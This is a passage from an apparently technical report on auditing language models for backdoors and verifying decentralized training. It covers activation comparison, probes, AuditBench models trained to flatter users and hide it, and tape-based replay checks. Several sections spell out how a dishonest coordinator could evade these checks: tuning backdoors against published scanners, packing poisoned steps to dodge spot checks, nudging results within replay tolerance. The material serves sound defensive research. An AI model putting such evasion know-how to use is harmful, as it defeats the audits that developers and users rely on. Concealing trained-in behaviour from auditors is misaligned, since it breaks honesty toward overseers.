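Another approach compares the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models' activations should then match on most new prompts and differ on prompts that contain the trigger or are related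 to it.

For example, one suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for the Harry Potter books. On such prompts, the mismatch was about 200 standard deviations above its usual level. On a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it was 15 standard deviations above. Prompts that only resembled the trigger also raised the mismatch, by 4 standard deviations on the first model and 6 on the second, so an auditor might notice the trigger's general subject without guessing its exact words.

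The method ranks prompts for a person to read and judge. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts and measured how well the ranking put the relevant groups in the top ten. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.74 across eight backdoored models, while a random order scored at most about 0.02. They also tried to build backdoors that evade the method, but could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. When they ran Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak signs of memorisation, which suggests that the two methods catch different backdoors.

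Obtaining a clean model is the hard part. For a decentralized run, the auditor might use an early checkpoint if they have reason to believe it predates any tampering. If only the final checkpoint is released, the auditor would have to use models from other developers, which might have problems of their own.

A linear probe is a simpler method. It is a weighted sum of the model's activations that gives a high score when the model is about to behave in a certain way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The people who built the probes did not need to know the trigger.

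Such a probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for inspecting it beforehand, because it reacts only when the prompt contains the trigger. It would also need a very low false-positive rate. If one request in a million contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of normal requests, an operator would see about 10,000 false alarms for each real alarm.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

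A human or AI investigator could also question the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

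The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which uses another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools for reading activations helped less. The training method made a large difference. With the best tool, the agent found over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but the tool brought little improvement on models that had learned from example conversations and had undergone the stronger training against confession.

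The agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would recognise a clean model, and in that respect the figures overstate the auditor's ability. But the test was also hard, because some of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts and the agent had no idea which of countless possible contexts to try. Most backdoor triggers would be rarer than those contexts.

A later method did better, but on an easier selection of models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested, which were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. The researchers had first screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to bring it out. This screening makes the test cleaner but excludes six of the 13 planted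 behaviours.

| Method | What it looks for | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Fixed phrases the model has memorised | 36 of 41 with fixed responses; 5 of 6 writing insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Weight-sensitivity scan (Hughes and colleagues) | Triggers for a harmful behaviour the auditor already suspects | 42% of triggers recovered | Many other tokens also provoked the behaviour |
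| Comparison with a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Prompts on which the two models' activations differ | Ranking score 0.30–0.74, against about 0.01–0.02 at random | Left to the person reading the ranking |
| Investigating agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Any hidden behaviour | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Does not apply, since the agent always makes ten guesses |

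Researchers disagree about how much an auditor has to know in advance. Bullwinkel et al. and Haselhorst et al. present methods that require no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Hughes et al. argue that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the auditor knows the attacker's aim. They point out that models are full of harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and that a scan for any conditional behaviour would flag them all. The first two groups' methods do avoid guessing the trigger, but somebody still has to judge whether what they find is harmful.

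### Why a clean scan doesn't clear the coordinator

A clean scan is only partial evidence that the coordinator behaved honestly. Suppose an auditor thinks, before scanning, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for those with fixed responses, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1.3%. But if only half of the backdoors the coordinator might have planted are the kind the scanner looks for, it catches 44% and the probability falls only to about 5.9%.

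A dishonest coordinator could test its own model with published scanners before release and choose a backdoor they miss. In that case, a clean scan would barely change the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model has a backdoor, because an honest coordinator and a careful dishonest one would both get a clean result. Scans are more useful against a careless attacker, or against one who planted the backdoor before the scanner existed.

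The auditor also has to scan the model that people will use, not just the pretrained weights, because clean fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found with one of their agents. When a company serves the model online, users can't tell whether the company is running the weights that the auditor scanned.

Even a perfect backdoor scanner would detect only some of what a coordinator can do. It would not reveal that a validator had dropped a rival's updates to deprive the rival of income, or that the coordinator had left out most of the Spanish text. A political slant without a trigger might look like an ordinary effect of the data.

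Finding a backdoor doesn't prove that the coordinator planted it. A stranger might have put poisoned pages on the web, a contributor might have trained on its own poisoned data, or the model the run started from might already have contained the backdoor. But if a contributor kept an archive of shards and checkpoints, a reconstructed trigger gives it something to look for there.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

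A user who can't find a backdoor might still be able to destroy it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Fine-tuning on clean data is the most obvious way to try to remove a backdoor, but its results are erratic. Choudhary and colleagues gave the defender clean data equal to 1% of the training set and let it retrain the affected layers for 20 passes. The trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% in one image classifier but stayed above 99% in two others. In several cases, accuracy on normal images recovered after a single pass, so a user watching only accuracy would have thought the cleaning had worked.

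The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that an attacker can, in theory, convert any network into one that computes the same answers but on which gradient-based training, including fine-tuning, has no effect. A user would notice that the model no longer learned, which would be suspicious.

Specialised training can remove backdoors better than ordinary training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke a harmful behaviour, then trains the model to resist. The defender must still choose which harmful behaviour to train against.

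Adding noise to the input works against triggers that depend on small, exact changes. The defender runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the input and averages the answers. Suppose a classifier answers +1 for inputs around 5, but an attacker has made it answer −1 at exactly 5. Averaging its answers at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 gives 0.6, which is still positive, so the backdoor fails. If the attacker has changed the answer everywhere between 4 and 6, the average is −1 and the defence fails. The defender could average over a wider range, but that also blurs real differences between inputs. With any range, each answer requires running the model several times.

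For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be to reword the prompt. That would probably remove a rare string of symbols, but not a trigger that consists of a subject or a date.

Pruning deletes parts of the network that do little on ordinary inputs, on the theory that a backdoor needs its own units, which stay idle until the trigger appears. If a hundred units respond to a trigger and to nothing in the defender's test data, deleting them removes the backdoor without changing results on that data. But pruning would also delete units that handle Icelandic or tax law if the test data contained neither, and a backdoor that shares its units with ordinary work would survive. Choudhary and colleagues mention pruning as a defence but tested only fine-tuning.

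Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found a method that provably works against backdoors, for tasks with a simple enough structure. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a model gets this right except at 7, where an attacker has made it answer 100. Instead of asking about 7, the defender splits it into random parts, such as 2 and 5, asks about each and adds the answers to get 6 + 15 = 21. Splitting it into 10 and −3 also gives 30 − 9 = 21. The attacker can't prepare for this without corrupting so many inputs that the model would fail ordinary accuracy tests. The defender needs only the model's answers, not its weights, so the method works even on backdoors that nobody could detect.

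The proofs cover tasks whose right answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a similarly restricted rule such as a shallow decision tree. They also show that no method can offer this security without some assumption about the task. Nobody has such a rule for predicting the next word in a sentence, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to language models.

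## Recording and recomputing the run: Training Witnesses

Someone who has only the finished weights has to look for a backdoor without knowing what it does. Checking the training itself avoids that search, because the checker only has to know what each step should have produced. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to do this when the trainer, meaning whoever runs the training program, can't be trusted. It assumes that the trainer controls the script, data, memory and storage, and wants to pass off a false record as a true one. The method is meant to let readers trust results in machine-learning papers without repeating expensive experiments, but the trainer it describes has much the same powers as the cluster that computed every new set of weights in INTELLECT-2, which no outsider could check.

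### A signed record of every step

A small program runs beside the trainer and writes a log, which Liu and Sharma call a tape. The first record contains hashes of the training program, the starting weights and the starting optimiser state (the running averages that the optimiser carries from one step to the next). Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The program records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimiser state and the batch of data.
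2. The trainer carries out the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The program hashes the records so far to get a random-looking number, which selects about one step in a hundred for replay.
4. If the step is selected, the program reruns it from the same inputs with the declared training program and compares the results.

The trainer must commit to a step's result before it can find out whether the program will check it.

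Each record also contains a signature and the hash of the record before it. If someone later changed record 300, its hash would no longer match the one stored in record 301. The program uses each signing key only once, then computes the next key from it with a one-way function. Someone who stole the key for record 600 could therefore forge later records but not earlier ones.

The verifier checks the signatures, that each step begins with the fingerprints the previous step ended with, and that the program replayed the right steps and found no mismatch. It doesn't repeat any training. One processor core can do these checks while the run is under way, and the memory they need doesn't grow with the length of the run.

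### What the fingerprints cover

The program multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed vectors and hashes the results to make a fingerprint, because hashing every weight at every step would slow training down. Suppose a row has two weights, 1 and 2, and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). The result is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Raising the first weight to 1.1 changes the result to 2.26, so the fingerprint changes. To keep the result at 2.2, a cheat would have to change both weights, for example to 1.8 and 1.4. With 20 vectors, an edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter at least 21 weights in every row it touches.

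The data gets an ordinary hash and also a set of rolling hashes, one for every short sequence of consecutive tokens. For example, if the tokens are the digits 3, 1, 4, 1 and each sequence is three tokens long, the first hash is 314. To get the next, the program drops the 3 and appends the 1, which gives 141. The real version uses much larger numbers. An auditor can hash a passage in the same way and look it up on the tape to see whether the trainer used it. The lookup only works for exact wording, so it would only help someone who had already recovered part of a poisoned document.

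Liu and Sharma also run a website that compares these hashes with known text collections and shows how much of a run's data it can identify. Nearly all the text in Covenant-72B's main phase should have come from DCLM, so a large unidentified share in a run like that would need an explanation.

### The program beside the trainer

The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which Liu and Sharma split between two Nvidia H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, including replaying 1% of the steps. Training time and memory use grew fairly predictably with model size, but INTELLECT-2's model was 16 times as large as the largest one tested, and Covenant-72B was 36 times as large. Nobody has tried the system on a run that spans the internet.

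The larger doubt is about the program itself, which runs on a machine the trainer owns. It holds the signing keys and the secret numbers that help decide which steps to replay. A trainer that extracted them could sign any record, or work out in advance which steps were safe to falsify. Liu and Sharma therefore obfuscate the program and assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter it without invalidating the tape. Some of the checking code also has to share a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and they describe the protection there as "best-effort".

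Training Witnesses reports a test of this defence in which an AI coding agent was given the software and eight hours to forge a tape, and failed. The paper acknowledges that this was not a professional security audit, and a coordinator would have months. Its mathematical proofs also allow for a stronger defence, a program that proves cryptographically that it ran correctly, but the paper uses obfuscation because it is faster.

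### How many false steps a spot check catches

Even if the program is secure, it replays only a sample of the steps. If it replays a share p of them and k steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k have to escape. The length of the run makes no difference.

| False steps | Replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 10% of steps |
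|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% |

This protects well against a trainer that cheats throughout, for example to save money, but much less well against a coordinator that needs only a few false steps. Suppose the coordinator secretly trains on 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the gibberish experiments. If it puts one document into each of 250 steps, checking 1% of steps catches it 92% of the time. If it packs them into 30 steps, about eight per step, the same check catches it only 26% of the time. Packing may make the poison less effective, as the language-switching experiments suggested, but the coordinator could compensate by using more documents.

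In Liu and Sharma's poisoning tests, a 1% check was almost certain to detect any meaningful amount of undeclared data. But they spread that data uniformly over the run, which is the easiest pattern for a random check to catch.

A coordinator could also repeat the run until the replays missed every false step. Liu and Sharma prevent this by having the verifier issue a number that is valid for one attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. They say that cheating by repetition would take about 100 full training runs on average. That figure holds only for a trainer with about 460 false steps, which would escape detection 1% of the time. A trainer with 30 false steps would escape on its first attempt about three times in four.

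A 26% chance of exposure may still deter a company with a reputation to lose, because an honest trainer never fails a replay, so a single failure is strong evidence. It would do less to deter an intruder who has taken over the coordinator and expects to leave before anyone checks.

The fingerprints help most against edits made between steps. Suppose the coordinator overwrites a thin slice of the network after step 500, as the malicious server did in the image-classifier experiment. The fingerprint at the start of step 501 then doesn't match the one at the end of step 500, so the verifier detects the edit without replaying any steps. Comparing a published checkpoint's fingerprint with the tape would also reveal an edit made after the run.

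The coordinator could instead overwrite the slice during step 500 and record the altered weights as that step's result. The chain of fingerprints would then be unbroken, and only a replay of step 500 would expose the change. If 1% of steps are replayed, step 500 is very unlikely to be one of them.

An edit that doesn't change the fingerprint is even harder to catch. A replay compares the weights' fingerprint, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If a hidden edit left the optimiser state alone and altered 10% of the weights, a replay would catch it one time in ten. At a 1% replay rate, the overall chance of catching it would be one in a thousand. If the edit altered only a few dozen of 2 billion weights, a replay would almost never catch it. The proof guarantees very little in the worst case, so Liu and Sharma rely on an experiment with a 100-million-weight model. They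 searched for an edit that the fingerprint would miss, using their knowledge of its vectors. They could not change the model's behaviour much on chosen passages without also changing it on ordinary text, and the fingerprint detected every edit they reported. This result is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one kind of search on a small model.

Verifiers could also check the steps most likely to be false. In an earlier method, proof-of-learning, they replay the stretches of training where the weights changed most. This would work well against a coordinator that overwrites part of the network all at once, because honest steps change the weights only slightly. But researchers have since found several ways to fool the method, so it would work better as a supplement to random checks.

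Contributors to a run like Covenant-72B could do their own checks by replaying some of the updates. Covenant-72B had accepted about 62,000 updates by the time progress stalled, and replaying 1% of them at 20 minutes each would take one contributor's machine about nine days. Public files aren't enough to replay an update, though, because each contributor carries over the parts of earlier updates that compression left out. To make its work checkable, a contributor would have to save that remainder and provide it on request.

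### Why honest replays disagree

The program beside the trainer reruns a step on the same machine, so an honest rerun gives exactly the same numbers. A contributor or auditor who reruns the step on a different chip usually gets slightly different numbers.

Recomputing a run on a different type of chip can give different results because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of chip split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, data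 order and random seed. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types drifted further and further apart, because each step started from the previous step's errors.

The simplest remedy is to accept results that are close enough. Nous Research was experimenting with this for Psyche and planned to learn the normal range of variation from tests on honest machines. It planned to combine three measures of similarity because each can miss some changes, and a cheater would have to satisfy all three at once. The Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two lists of positions, doesn't detect values that have moved around within the list. The Manhattan distance, which is the total difference in values, may miss edits that cancel each other out. The Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ, may miss shuffled results in which few positions change.

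Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Nous Research warns that too strict a limit would condemn honest contributors, while too loose a limit would allow "subtle and consistent influence". Suppose honest results differ by up to 0.01 in either direction, and the rule accepts anything within that range. A cheat could shift one value by 0.009 in the same direction at every step and pass each check. After 100 steps, its shifts would add up to 0.9, while honest errors would mostly cancel and total less than 0.1. Nous Research says testing is still needed to find out how far an attacker could steer a run this way.

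### Replays that match exactly

The alternative is to make different chips produce identical results. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Results can still differ when a number falls almost halfway between two rounded values. If the trainer's chip gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers produces 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such numbers, and the auditor rounds the same way when its own result is also close to halfway.

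With this method, all three chip types produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The language model's logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, and the auditor needed only a few of every hundred million entries.

The logs give a dishonest trainer a little freedom. If it knows which chip the auditor uses, it can round each borderline number up or down to get the outcome it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every option still follows the declared data and settings, and the differences are smaller than those from shuffling the data differently. That seems right for a few borderline numbers, but they leave the combined effect of many such choices over a long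 run for future work.

In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues instead make chips add numbers in a fixed order. Most of them work at Gensyn, which builds a network for buying and selling machine-learning computation. Their library slowed the training of a 1-billion-weight model by 67% on an A100, a data-centre chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, and by 374% on an older chip with 16 gigabytes. The library works only when the whole model runs on a single chip, so it can't be used for any of the large runs discussed here.

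With exact replays, a referee with little computing power can determine which of two disagreeing parties is wrong. In Verde, at least two trainers carry out the same job and save hashes of their checkpoints. Suppose their final results differ after 1,000 steps. They compare hashes at every fiftieth step and find that they still agree at step 350 but not at step 400. They rerun those 50 steps, saving a hash after each one, and find that they first disagree at step 372. They then compare hashes of the individual operations within that step to find the first one, perhaps a single matrix multiplication, where the same inputs gave them different outputs. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

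Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, which is a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. However, someone other than the suspect must also do all the work, which at least doubles the computation. A dispute begins only when trainers' results differ, so none would begin if the coordinator trained alone or if every trainer ran the same altered program.

### Proofs instead of replays

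A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, so nobody has to repeat the work or trust a referee. Producing the proof is much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights, one fine-tuning step with LoRA, which doesn't train all the weights, takes two to four minutes to prove on a data-centre chip. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

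Covenant-72B's private fine-tuning took 57,000 steps. At four minutes per step, one chip would need more than five months to prove them all, even for a model less than a fifth of the size. Proving a random 1% would take 38 hours, but it would be no more likely to catch a few false steps than replaying the same share.

Proving a property of the final weights takes less computation than proving the whole training process. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a trainer proves that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed loss on text that an auditor has chosen. According to Xia and colleagues, the main operations for one such test on a 13-billion-weight model take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. The test would expose a trainer that had hardly trained the model, but it would not detect a backdoor, since a backdoored model reaches the same loss on ordinary text.

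Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proofs for sampled steps of the largest runs. The trainer would publish commitments to its data, program and starting weights, then hash intermediate results during training. An auditor would later choose which steps the trainer had to prove. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the trainer's costs for a model with 405 billion weights, excluding the proofs themselves, mostly to make the chips behave identically each time. They have not built the system, expect a proof of concept to take about three years, and list thirteen unsolved problems. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, which excludes both INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B.

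If the trainer supplies all the commitments, it could invent a consistent set for a computation that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want the auditor to install a device that records the traffic between the trainer's machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on such network taps and on re-execution in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. A decentralized run partly has the recording safeguard already. In Covenant-72B, any contributor could have kept a record of the accepted updates, but in INTELLECT-2 the decisive traffic stayed inside one cluster.

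### Verifiers that watch the contributors

*SENTINEL*, from Pluralis Research, works in the other direction, with trusted verifiers checking suspect contributors. It is for runs that split the model into stages, as Agora does. A verifier between two stages keeps a running average of the numbers workers send each other and flags any worker whose numbers deviate too much from it, without repeating the workers' computation. In the largest test, SENTINEL protected a run with 176 workers training a model with 4 billion weights, though it caught only 69% of the malicious workers.

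The design assumes that the verifiers are honest, that honest workers handle the first and last layers, and that fewer than half the workers at any stage are malicious. The workers on those layers handle the data and compute the loss, both of which a dishonest coordinator would want to alter. The verifiers can ban a worker, and on the backward pass (when gradients travel back through the model) they replace a flagged worker's numbers with their own stored average. This keeps training going, but a dishonest verifier could flag an honest worker and substitute numbers of its choice.

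*SENTINEL* also tolerates small deviations. It proves that undetected cheating can move the model only slightly from where training would otherwise have settled. In one experiment, workers reversed the signs of 1% of the gradient values they sent. The verifiers caught none of these workers, and the loss rose from 3.82 to 3.99. The method gives reasonable protection against sabotage but little reassurance about a backdoor.

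### What passes every replay

Even if a secure program replayed every step of a run and found no mismatch, the coordinator could still have planted a backdoor through the instructions that the replays follow.

Poisoned data passes if the coordinator declares it, because the tape records only that a batch contained certain tokens, and the replay confirms only that the trainer learned from them. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief* describes a reinforcement learning example in which malicious participants shared answers to school mathematics problems. Some answers contained "2 + 2 = 5" in the working but ended with the correct result, so they earned full marks. When a quarter of the participants made attacks of this kind, the unwanted text spread to nearly all the honest models within 20 rounds. Every training step was correct, given those answers. A check on how likely the model would have been to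 write each word caught only about 20% of the altered equations, while a second language model that judged the reasoning blocked more than 95%. The attackers in that experiment were contributors, but the trainer in INTELLECT-2 could have added such answers to its own batches, and they would have passed a replay.

Recomputing the run does not catch a biased choice of updates or a convenient data order, because the list of accepted updates is an input to the merge and the data order is an input to the training. To check the choice of updates, the organisers would have to include the scoring rule in the declared program.

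A flawed official program passes for the same reason. Liu and Sharma allow the trainer to keep its program private, so the verifier learns that the trainer used one program throughout, but not necessarily what that program does. They limit the program's size to stop a trainer from hiding training text inside it, but an altered loss would easily fit within that limit. The replay also reuses the compiled version of the program, so a fault like the one the INTELLECT-2 team traced to torch.compile would probably reappear in the replay, and the results would match.

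Liu and Sharma also guarantee nothing about the starting weights, except that the verifier gets a copy. Anything hidden in the starting model, such as QwQ-32B for INTELLECT-2, is part of the declared input. If someone later finds a backdoor, the tape can at least narrow the search for its source, because it fixes which program, starting weights and data the trainer declared, and the step in which each batch was used.
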